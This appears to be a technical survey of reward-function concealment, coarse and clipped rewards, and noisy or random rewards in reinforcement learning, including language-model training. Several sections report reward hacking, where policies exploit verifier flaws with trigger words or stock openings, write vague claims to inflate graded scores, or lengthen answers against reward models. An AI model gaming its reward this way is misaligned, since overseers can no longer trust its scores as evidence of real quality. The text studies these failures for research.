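One proposed way to hide a reward function is to choose the most random policy whose expected reward meets a threshold. Chirra and colleagues prove that this fails against an observer who knows exactly how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. If the threshold is above the expected reward of a uniformly random policy, the observer can use maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to recover a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one.

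1. The policies form a convex set when described by how often they take each action in each state, and entropy is strictly concave on that set. The most random policy that meets the threshold is therefore also the policy that maximizes λ times the expected reward plus the entropy, for some λ. Because the threshold is above the random policy's reward, λ is greater than zero.
2. The observer's algorithm searches for a reward function r̃ that would lead to the same policy under the same kind of objective. The observed policy is then optimal for both λr and r̃, with the same entropy bonus.
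3. Two reward functions that share such a policy must rank all policies identically. Multiplying r by a positive λ does not change its ranking, so r̃ ranks policies as r does.

The third step relies on a theorem Skalse and Abate proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the theorem holds because a policy of this kind determines the reward except for two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, which (without discounting) adds an amount set for that square when the robot enters a square and subtracts the same amount when it leaves. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Neither affects how policies compare. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*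 (2024) adds that two reward functions give the same ranking of all policies only if they differ by no more than these changes and a positive scale factor.

The example with three responses also fits this theorem. A threshold of 0.79 produces the table's policy for β = 0.5, and a threshold of 0.53 produces the one for β = 5. Both policies reveal the order A, B, C. Lowering the threshold reduces the reward but doesn't hide the ranking until the threshold reaches 0.5, where the policy becomes uniform.

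Chirra and colleagues also give a bound for an observer who has only a limited number of demonstrations, but it is informative only when the demonstrations far outnumber the possible policies, so their experiments are better evidence. With ten demonstrations, the observer recovered rewards good enough to train a nearly optimal policy, even at very low thresholds. When the observer knew the exact frequencies, accuracy varied with the task. On a distance scale where 0 is a perfect match and unrelated rewards score about 0.7, the recovered rewards scored 0.04 in small random environments, 0.15 on a 5 × 5 grid and 0.46 on a 10 × 10 grid. On the 10 × 10 grid, the algorithm therefore recovered less than is possible according to the theorem.

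### Penalizing information about the goal

Entropy measures how random the actions are, whatever the goal. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues instead penalize the mutual information between the goal and the action in each state (*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, 2018). An agent can then act predictably without penalty, as long as it acts the same way for every goal.

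The agent receives a randomly chosen goal at the start of each episode. The algorithm averages the agent's policies over all the goals and measures the KL divergence between the policy for the current goal and this average. The mean divergence over states and episodes equals the mutual information between the goal and the action, given the state. Training subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward at every step, so the agent learns to avoid actions that reveal the goal and situations in which it would later have to reveal it. The method requires no model of the observer. The KL penalty in RLHF has the same form, with a fixed reference policy in place of the average.

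Strouse and colleagues first tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with the goal in either the top left or the top right corner. The agent trained to hide its goal went straight up for as long as it could before turning, which added no steps to its path. They then trained a second agent that had to infer the goal by watching the first. The second agent took about 30% longer to reach the goal than when the first had learned to signal its intentions.

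In a second game, each of two doors had its own key. A master key opened both, so fetching it hid which door the first agent was heading for, but it lay on a longer route. Without the penalty, the first agent always took the shorter route, and its rival reached the right door first or at the same time in nearly every episode. With the penalty, the agent learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs. A rival trained against these agents beat or tied them in far fewer than half of the episodes.

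If the mutual information is zero, no observer can guess the goal better than chance from the actions. An agent that always ends up at the right door cannot keep it at zero, so the penalty, like the noise on the vehicle's rewards, can only delay when an observer discovers the goal.

*Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (Cundy and Ermon, 2020) applies a similar penalty to private facts that the policy uses, such as a user's location. In one example, an assistant connects its owner to websites through one of four servers, and choosing the fastest server reveals which of four internet addresses the owner has. The trained policy gave up the first step's reward to buy a VPN, which made all the servers reasonably fast, and then used the same server for everyone. A single action revealed 0.004 nats about the address, and the total reward was 8.1. Wang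 and Hegde's Q-learning with functional noise still revealed 0.11 nats at its highest noise level and earned 7.5. Functional noise was designed to protect the reward function rather than the owner's address, so the comparison favours the penalty.

The penalty can also leave in place information that its estimator doesn't detect. In a task where an agent had to keep a moving particle near a point, Cundy and Ermon's training drove the mutual information to zero, as measured by an estimator that assumed normal distributions. A more flexible estimator showed that the information rose again later in the episode.

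Both methods protect against someone who watches the agent's behaviour. Strouse and colleagues' agent receives its goal as an input, so anyone with its weights can compute what it would do for each goal. A designer who wanted to hide their objective this way would also have to specify alternative objectives and train the policy to behave similarly under all of them.

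## Clipped and quantized rewards: proofs and training runs

A designer who doesn't want a random policy can make the rewards coarser instead. Three methods are common, and each discards different information about the reward.

Deterministic rounding moves each reward to the nearest allowed level. With a level at every tenth, 0.62 and 0.64 both become 0.6, and a learner that sees only the rounded rewards can't tell them apart, however many samples it collects. Rounding can also reverse the order of two actions. Suppose the only levels are 0 and 1. An action that always earns 0.4 now gets 0, while an action that earns a reward of 1 in 30% of trials and 0 in the rest keeps its average of 0.3, so the worse action looks better.

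Stochastic rounding moves a reward to one of the two neighbouring levels at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the original reward. With levels at 0 and 1, a reward of 0.62 becomes 1 62% of the time and 0 otherwise. A single rounded reward reveals little, but about 4,700 observations of each reward would be enough to separate 0.62 from 0.64 by two standard errors.

Clipping replaces every reward beyond a fixed limit with the limit itself. It keeps small differences between rewards inside the limits but erases the size and order of those outside. With limits of −1 and 1, rewards of 25 and 1,600 both become 1, so two rewards of 25 count for twice as much as one of 1,600.

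Stochastic rounding doesn't provide differential privacy on its own, despite its randomness. A reward of 0 never rounds to 1, so observing a single 1 rules out a reward of 0. If the designer rescales rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range 0.27 to 0.73 before rounding, the probability of either result differs between any two rewards by a factor of at most e, which gives ε = 1. This is equivalent to stochastically rounding the original reward to one bit and then applying randomized response.

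### One bit per reward in bandit problems

*Solving Multi-Arm Bandit Using a Few Bits of Communication* (Hanna, Yang and Fragouli, 2021) considers a central learner that has devices such as small drones or wearable sensors try actions and report the rewards over a wireless link. The paper studies how few bits per reward the learner needs, since sending fewer bits saves bandwidth.

For rewards between 0 and 1, stochastic rounding to one bit is enough. Given a reward r, the expected message is

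1 · r + 0 · (1 − r) = r,

so the messages for an action have the same average μ as its rewards. Their variance is μ(1 − μ), which never exceeds 1/4.

UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard bandit algorithm, always chooses the action with the highest average reward still plausible given the data. Its regret guarantee requires only that the observations have the right average and a limited spread, and the one-bit messages meet both conditions. With k actions and n trials, the regret is at most of order √(nk log n), with or without rounding.

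The two bounds match because both cover rewards that already vary as much as coin flips. Rounding slows learning more when rewards vary less. If one action always earns exactly 0.6 and another exactly 0.5, one trial of each at full precision reveals the better action, while one-bit messages require about 200 trials of each.

The loss is much larger when the range of rewards is wide compared with their usual variation. Suppose rewards can lie anywhere from −100 to 100 but typically vary by about 1 around their average. One-bit rounding turns each reward into −100 or 100. The learner then needs about 80,000 trials of each action to distinguish two actions whose averages are near zero and differ by 1, compared with eight at full precision. The regret bound of Hanna and colleagues for rewards between −λ and λ grows in proportion to λ.

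Their solution, QuBan, concentrates the levels where rewards are likely to fall.

1. The learner sends the device its current estimate of the average reward.
2. The device places a grid of levels around that estimate, with a spacing equal to the typical variation σ.
3. It rounds the reward stochastically to one of the two nearest levels.
4. It sends a short code if the level is near the estimate and a longer one if it is far away, so rewards can be unbounded.

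After many trials, QuBan uses at most 3.4 bits per reward on average, and its regret bound is at most 1.5 times the bound without rounding. Hanna and colleagues also prove that a scheme needs at least 2.2 bits on average to keep the rounding error as small as their analysis requires. In simulations with 100 actions, QuBan used about three bits per reward and had almost the same regret as full precision. One-bit rounding did much worse in most cases, and even five-bit rounding over a fixed range did not match QuBan.

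The 2.2-bit limit depends on that requirement for the rounding error, and one bit can be enough for related problems. *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback* (Lau and Scarlett, 2025) studies a learner that tries to find the action with the highest median reward, or some other quantile. After each trial, the learner asks whether the reward was at most some threshold and gets a yes or no. Half the rewards exceed the median, so the learner can find it by binary search, repeating the question at each threshold to allow for chance. Very large rewards don't distort the result because the answer depends only on which side of the threshold a reward falls. The number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the range of possible rewards, and it nearly matches the minimum for a learner that sees every reward in full.

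Averages are harder to estimate than quantiles because they depend on the size of rare, large rewards. *Order-Optimal Sequential 1-Bit Mean Estimation in General Tail Regimes* (Lau and Scarlett, 2026) shows that one-bit answers can be enough if the learner chooses each threshold after seeing the earlier answers. The method first finds the region that contains the average, then estimates how often rewards fall in different intervals around it. The width of the range it must search adds only a logarithmic term to the number of samples. If only a limit on the variance is known, one-bit feedback also multiplies the number of samples by a logarithmic factor, which no method can avoid.

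If the learner must fix all its thresholds in advance, the number of samples it needs grows at least in proportion to λ/σ. The thresholds in Hanna and colleagues' one-bit rounding can be fixed in advance, because sending 1 with probability r is the same as checking whether r exceeds a threshold drawn at random.

All these methods preserve the average or the quantile that determines which action is best, so they don't hide the ranking of actions.

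### Reward clipping in Atari games

Reward clipping became common in deep reinforcement learning as a way to train on games whose scores differ greatly in scale. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network by Q-learning to play seven Atari games. Large scores produce large training updates, so they changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, which let them use one learning rate for all seven games. They acknowledged that this could hurt performance, since the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. Later agents capped rewards at −1 and 1 instead.

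van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, describe the effects. In Pong, clipping changes nothing, because no reward is outside the limits. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth far less than a ghost, which can bring up to 1,600 points, but both count as 1 after clipping. The agent therefore maximizes how often it scores, not how much.

Pop-Art, an alternative to reward clipping, keeps a running average and standard deviation of the values the network is learning to predict and uses them to normalize those values. Whenever these statistics change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions in the original units stay the same. Without this adjustment, one very large reward would distort all the network's existing predictions.

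Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human 100%, the median difference was 0.4 percentage points in favour of Pop-Art and the mean difference was 34. Scores rose sharply on Centipede and Gopher, and on Frostbite they went from below half the human score to near human level. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent learned to hunt ghosts with Pop-Art.

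Performance got substantially worse in other games, including Video Pinball and Star Gunner. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent went straight for the valuable mothership and so advanced to the next level, while the agent trained on clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Both agents planned only about a dozen seconds ahead, so training on the true rewards did not always lead to the best long-term play. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes that counting rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

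Adaptive scaling mattered more when one agent had to learn all 57 games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent with Pop-Art reached a median of 110% of the human score with clipped rewards and 101% with the original ones. Without Pop-Art, the medians were about 60% and close to zero, respectively. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested agents on a small game called Catch with all rewards multiplied by 1,000. An ordinary agent scored 0.002 and one with Pop-Art scored 0.996. When the rewards were divided by 1,000 instead, both failed.

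In Ms. Pac-Man, clipping also hid part of the objective. The clipped agent treated ghosts and pellets alike, so an observer could not tell from its play that ghosts were worth more. With Pop-Art, the agent hunted ghosts, which made their higher value obvious. The clipped agent scored lower because it ignored this difference.

Clipping a reward does not hide information that the agent can observe elsewhere. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) notes that a system could read its reward from the score that Atari games display on the screen. The researchers wanted their system to infer the reward from the gameplay, so they covered the score in all seven games they used. They also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

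### Pass/fail and graded rewards for language models

Experiments with language models also compare coarse and fine rewards, usually to make training more stable or to stop models from exploiting flaws in the reward. These experiments measure capability and don't test what an observer could learn about the designer, so they are only indirect evidence about secrecy.

Many of these training runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The algorithm samples several answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying all the rewards by ten therefore has essentially no effect. If every answer in a group receives the same reward, the group contributes nothing to training. This often happens with pass/fail rewards on hard problems.

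Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested whether partial credit helps. They trained models on 3,521 programming problems with either a reward of 1 for passing every test or a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed, keeping everything else the same. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts. RLOO is an algorithm similar to GRPO, but it does not divide by the standard deviation.

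| Starting model and algorithm | One attempt: pass/fail | One attempt: graded | 16 attempts: pass/fail | 16 attempts: graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The graded reward sped up early learning in the first of these settings, but the advantage disappeared, even though 47% of the answers in the groups that contributed to training had an intermediate score. Li and colleagues explain that the fraction of tests passed is a poor measure of progress, because a crude shortcut can pass most tests and a nearly correct program can fail many through one small error. In the first setting, the two trained models had the same result, success or failure, on 97% of the training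 problems. A designer of such a task could therefore withhold the partial scores with almost no loss of capability.

Smaller comparisons found similarly slight differences. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to use tools, with either an exact-match reward or partial credit for overlapping words. The model averaged 48.0% over five benchmarks with the exact-match reward and 48.2% with partial credit. *R3S* (2026) rewarded translations of mathematics problems and reached 47.4% on a multilingual mathematics benchmark with two reward levels and 46.8% with three. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a reward equal to the share of supported claims performed marginally better.

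Training with a pass/fail reward doesn't work when the model almost never passes. In a word-categorization task in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), the strict reward stayed near zero for 100,000 episodes. With a graded reward based on similarity of meaning, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends graded rewards only if a higher score means a better answer, since a model can otherwise raise its score without improving its answers.

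Chen, Asai and colleagues observed this problem when they trained Qwen3-8B to make fewer false statements (*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, 2025). Their binary reward is 1 if a second model finds no contradiction between the whole answer and a set of web documents. The graded alternative, VeriScore, splits the answer into claims and measures how well the documents support them.

| Measure | Before training | Binary reward | Graded reward |
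|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 37.5% | 40.6% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 27.6% | 42.3% |
| Score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness | 54.7 | 53.9 | 42.2 |

The model trained with the graded reward learned to write vague statements that were trivially true, or to add correct but irrelevant facts. With the binary reward, the average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6).

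The number of levels was only part of the reason. It also mattered that the binary reward judged the answer as a whole. When Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a pass/fail reward with a cutoff at 0.5, the quality of the answers still fell. However, when they asked the same second model for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a verdict, the policy exploited its bias toward certain styles. The policy could exploit the binary reward too, by writing very short answers when the KL penalty was too weak.

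### Bounding and grouping reward-model scores

A reward model's score has no natural maximum, and training can push it up long after the answers have stopped improving. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to limit the scores in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B on one reward model with PPO, an algorithm that also trains a second network to predict future reward. Another language model then judged how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's, correcting for length.

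| Treatment of the score | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% |
| Rescale by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Apply the sigmoid σ to the lead over a reference answer | 70.8% |

Clipping failed completely, and the answers grew to more than three times their original length, possibly because the limits moved with the running average and so rose as the policy learned to exploit the reward model. A fixed ceiling did reduce exploitation in another test. The sigmoid's advantage was smaller with GRPO, which doesn't need a value network.

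A bounded reward can still be fine-grained. The sigmoid turns a lead of 3 into 0.953 and a lead of 6 into 0.998, and anyone who sees these values at full precision can calculate the original leads. The sigmoid mainly changes how much the policy gains from a higher score. The first three points of lead add 0.45 to the reward, and the next three add only 0.045. To limit the information as well, the designer would have to round the rewards, for example to one decimal place, which would make both of them 1.0.

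In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that many small differences in score are meaningless. One of their test questions asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, which has several correct answers. One reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles. It gave Jack Sock, who did not win one, −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

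They prove that if such errors are always smaller than half the gap between a good and a bad answer, a well-placed threshold removes all of them and still separates good from bad. Finding that threshold is hard. In their tests, a cutoff at the median score ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 68% of the time, while the same model's raw scores did so 99% of the time.

Their method instead scores each answer four times, with small parts of the reward model randomly switched off, to estimate how uncertain the score is. It then groups answers whose scores probably don't differ meaningfully and uses the group's rank as the reward. This separated right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time and treated 53% of equally good answers as equal, up from 42%.

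One of their experiments comes close to testing concealment. They built a reward model from comparisons in which 80% of the pairs favoured correct answers and 20% favoured hedged wording such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores learned to hedge excessively and became less correct. A policy trained on grouped scores hedged much less and stayed correct. Clipping worked when 10% of the pairs favoured hedging but failed badly at 20%.

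If hedging had been a minor preference of the designer rather than a planted flaw, grouping would have made it harder to notice in the policy's behaviour while preserving the main objective. Viswanathan and colleagues did not test whether someone could still recover such a preference from the policy.

They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four existing reward models and two strengths of KL penalty, and tested it on three benchmarks. Grouping improved 10 of the 24 results by more than one standard deviation. They report no significant declines, but that claim is weak with so few runs per setting. In one setting, average accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one of the three runs collapsed, but the runs varied too much for the drop to count as significant.

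### What one bit per answer adds up to

Li and colleagues' runs had 768 training steps, each with 64 problems and 16 answers per problem, which makes 786,432 pass/fail rewards per run. By the counting bound, these rewards can carry at most 786,432 bits, or about 98 kilobytes. That is around 16,000 words of plain text, far more than most designers would need to describe what they want.

*sft v rl* (2025) reports a similar estimate by John Schulman of Thinking Machines, in which the rewards for 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each convey at most 320,000 bits. An adapter is a set of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. The smallest common kind has about three million parameters for an eight-billion-parameter model, which is more than enough to store everything the rewards convey. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* cites the same figure, roughly one bit per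 episode, as a reason to use small adapters.

If only 10% of answers pass, the limit for Li and colleagues' runs falls to about 369,000 bits, and most of that information is about which programs work.

Still, a small fraction of the total could identify an objective that pretraining has already made plausible. Selecting a behaviour the model already has takes far fewer bits than specifying a new one, which may also help explain why such sparse rewards change a model so much, the puzzle in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*.

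A developer who trains several models and keeps the best one also reveals information through that choice. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of N finished runs adds at most log₂ N bits, or three bits for eight runs. A developer who trains on coarse rewards but selects the final model by its detailed scores should count these bits too.

The information a one-bit reward reveals about an objective depends on how the designer produces the bit. Suppose a designer passes every answer of at most T words, where T is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,024, so finding T takes 10 bits. A group of 16 answers of random length narrows T to a range of about 110 words on average. With 1,000 answers, the range is about two words, so someone with the training log learns T almost exactly. The trained policy may reveal less, because it can settle on answers much shorter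 than T.

If T is 200, no number of these rewards can reveal whether the designer prefers 50 words to 100, because both lengths always pass. If the designer instead scores the two lengths 0.8 and 0.7 and rounds the scores stochastically, about 150 answers of each length are enough to detect the preference.

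## Experiments with noisy and random rewards

The pass/fail rewards in those runs were coarse but mostly correct, whereas randomized response deliberately makes some rewards wrong. Developers often train on wrong rewards by accident because the programs that check answers make mistakes. A test suite can miss a bug, and a checker can reject 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2. Experiments on such mistakes show how much noise training can withstand, but they don't test what an observer could learn about the designer.

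### The threshold between learning and failure

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a verifier (whatever checks the answers) with two numbers. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that it passes, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes. The difference between them is

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

A perfect verifier has J = 1 and a coin flip has J = 0. J is negative if wrong answers pass more often than correct ones.

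Their model follows the policy's answers to a single question during training with GRPO. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer and σ the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. Correct answers earn J more than wrong ones on average, and GRPO divides this difference by σ. The probability of a wrong answer then changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. All the other factors are positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, p falls toward zero, however noisy the verdicts are. At J = 0 nothing pushes p either way, and below zero the policy learns to answer wrongly. If the policy never answers a question correctly, even a perfect verifier can't help, because there is no correct answer to reinforce.

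For randomized response, J is the factor by which the flips shrink any lead in expected reward, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). This is 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.91 at ε = 3. Because J is positive for every ε above zero, the noise in this model slows the learning of the designer's objective but doesn't prevent it. When half the answers are wrong, training at ε = 1 is 2.2 times slower than with clean rewards. The slowdown grows as the policy improves, because clean rewards become nearly uniform, which shrinks σ and speeds up the updates, while noisy rewards keep varying. At ε = 1, training is about 3.4 times slower when 10% of answers are wrong and almost 10 times slower when 1% are.

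These figures assume groups large enough for random variation to average out. Real groups contain perhaps 8 or 16 answers, and the variation doesn't shrink as J does, so the data needed grows more like 1/J², as in the earlier theorems.

With a KL penalty, noise also changes where training ends. The penalty pulls p toward the reference policy's value, and p settles where this pull balances the push from the reward. Under a strong penalty, the improvement is roughly proportional to J/β. If the reference policy answers a question correctly half the time, randomized response at ε = 0.1 leaves about a twentieth of the improvement that noiseless rewards would give, unless the developer makes β about 20 times smaller.

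### Programming experiments with false verdicts

Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight programs per problem and no KL penalty. They flipped the verdict on each program at random, with a fresh draw every time. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table gives averages over five runs.

| J | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs failed | Problems solved after training | Change in points |
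|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The boundary falls where the model predicts. Every noisy run was still behind clean training when the runs stopped after two passes through the problems, so they don't show that noisy training eventually catches up.

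At J = 0.3, passing wrong programs did more harm than failing correct ones. Rad and colleagues cite their long-run rates to support this result, but those rates imply the opposite. Their equation does predict the observed result at the low accuracy of these runs. When 87% of programs are wrong and none of those pass, nearly all rewards are 0, so σ is small and the policy moves about 2.3 times as fast as it does when wrong programs pass and no correct ones fail.

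The run at J = −0.1 shows that very little information can redirect a policy. The model almost stopped solving problems, although each reward carried at most about 0.007 bits about whether the program was correct, or roughly 1,200 bits over the 164,000 rewards in a run. Some of the fall may have occurred because responses that exceeded the length limit automatically received a reward of 0, which Rad and colleagues think may have lowered J further.

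J does not measure privacy. Neither run at J = 0.3 satisfies differential privacy at any ε, because if no wrong program ever passes, a single pass proves that a program was correct. The run at J = 0.7 has ε ≈ 2.1 for each verdict and kept almost three-quarters of the improvement. But each problem received 16 verdicts over the two passes through the dataset, so the total ε for its hidden tests is about 33.

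### Noise shared by all answers to a question

To avoid this accumulation, a designer has to draw the noise once for each question and reuse it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes two experiments in which all the answers to a question shared the same flip.

Lv and colleagues reversed every reward on a fixed share of the questions. With 40% of questions reversed (J = 0.2 on average), Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With clean rewards, it reached 75.9%. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing, as the threshold implies. Training favours wrong answers on the reversed questions, but the skills that help on the other questions apparently carry over. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4.

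On programming tasks, Plesner and colleagues found that flipping the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups of answers kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run. Flipping the rewards for 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One possible reason is that GRPO magnifies isolated flips. If all 16 answers in a group are correct, their rewards are equal and have no effect, even if all are flipped. If only one is flipped, that answer gets a penalty 15 times as large as the boost to each of the others, and dividing by the small standard deviation enlarges both.

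A shared flip can also fail to hide the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 7 and the policy tries 7, 12 and 15. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the flipped ones are 0, 1 and 1. Only one answer can be correct, so anyone who sees both 12 and 15 rewarded knows that the rewards are flipped and that the answer is 7. The same flip does protect a preference between two responses, because either response could be the preferred one.

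To hide an answer key, the designer would have to randomize the answer itself. For a multiple-choice question with ten options, randomized response at ε = 1 keeps the true answer 23% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine. The average J is only 0.15, and training on the question usually rewards one fixed wrong answer.

Zhu and Kang tested a more harmful kind of fixed wrong answer, taken from the model's own mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answer key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. With an entirely wrong key, correct answers never pass and J is negative, so the simple model predicts a collapse on the training questions. The much smaller loss on test questions shows that the simple model, which follows one question at a time, is poor at predicting how training on some questions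 affects accuracy on others.

### Errors that a policy can exploit

Some ordinary verifiers are about as noisy as randomized response. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, giving a J of 0.90, about the same as randomized response at ε = 3. A language model used as the verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, giving a J of 0.50, the same as Warner's coins. These errors don't provide the same privacy as randomized response, because many of them depend on features such as an answer's format, and someone who has the verifier can predict them.

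Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some property of the answer. Random errors mostly slow learning. A systematic error can be much worse if it rewards something the policy can learn to produce.

Egashira and colleagues built arithmetic tasks with a planted flaw of this kind. When the checker passed any answer that contained the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it instead passed any answer that began with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a language-model judge that tended to approve stock openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

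The value of J at the start of training does not predict this. If one wrong answer in a hundred contains the trigger, the false-positive rate is 1% and J is close to 1. Training then makes the trigger more common, until almost every wrong answer passes. A policy that never produces the trigger cannot exploit it, which may explain C. Zhang's finding that programming tests with gaps raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems.

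Adding randomized response to a flawed verifier doesn't fix the flaw. The noise multiplies every difference in expected reward by the same factor, so an answer with the trigger still has a higher expected reward than one without it.

Purely random errors also harm some models much more than others. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes with a KL penalty, and random flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi caution that 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and Qwen models respond unusually to rewards.

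### The dispute over random rewards

At J = 0, a policy should perform about as well after training as before. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found an exception in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps and varied the rule for giving a reward of 1. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Rule for a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 in points |
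|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 29.1 |
| The answer matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| The answer matches a known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| The response puts something in an answer box | 13.8 |

Training on a single problem with its correct answer raised the score by 26.0 points. Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, gained little or got worse under random rewards.

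In each of the competing explanations, the improvement draws on something Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already learned in pretraining. Shao and colleagues point to its habit of writing Python code as it reasons, although it can't run the code. Before reinforcement learning, it wrote code in 65% of its responses and got 61% of those right, compared with 28% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to over 95%. Making every response begin with a promise to use Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any further training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt scored 19.4 points higher than the default prompt.

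#### Clipping in the training algorithm

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping in GRPO favours such habits. GRPO makes several updates from each batch of responses, and clipping stops them from pushing the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) further once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. Unlike reward clipping, this applies to the policy's probabilities.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with two tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach either clipping limit, 0.4 or 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Random rewards push both tokens' probabilities up and down equally often, but clipping can stop only the downward pushes on the likelier token, so its probability tends to rise.

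When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain. These runs varied greatly, though, and some improved by chance.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment several times and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculated that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens and that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The repeated runs are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation than this calculation, because under random rewards the ordinary part averages out to zero over many responses, while a small bias from clipping accumulates.

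#### Memorized test questions

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included problems from the MATH-500 test. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model completed any problem from LiveMathBench, a newer set. If they are right, random rewards would help the model recall answers it had memorized.

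In tests on randomly generated arithmetic, which no model could have memorized, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the correct reward depended on how close the answer was, while the random reward was either 0 or 1.

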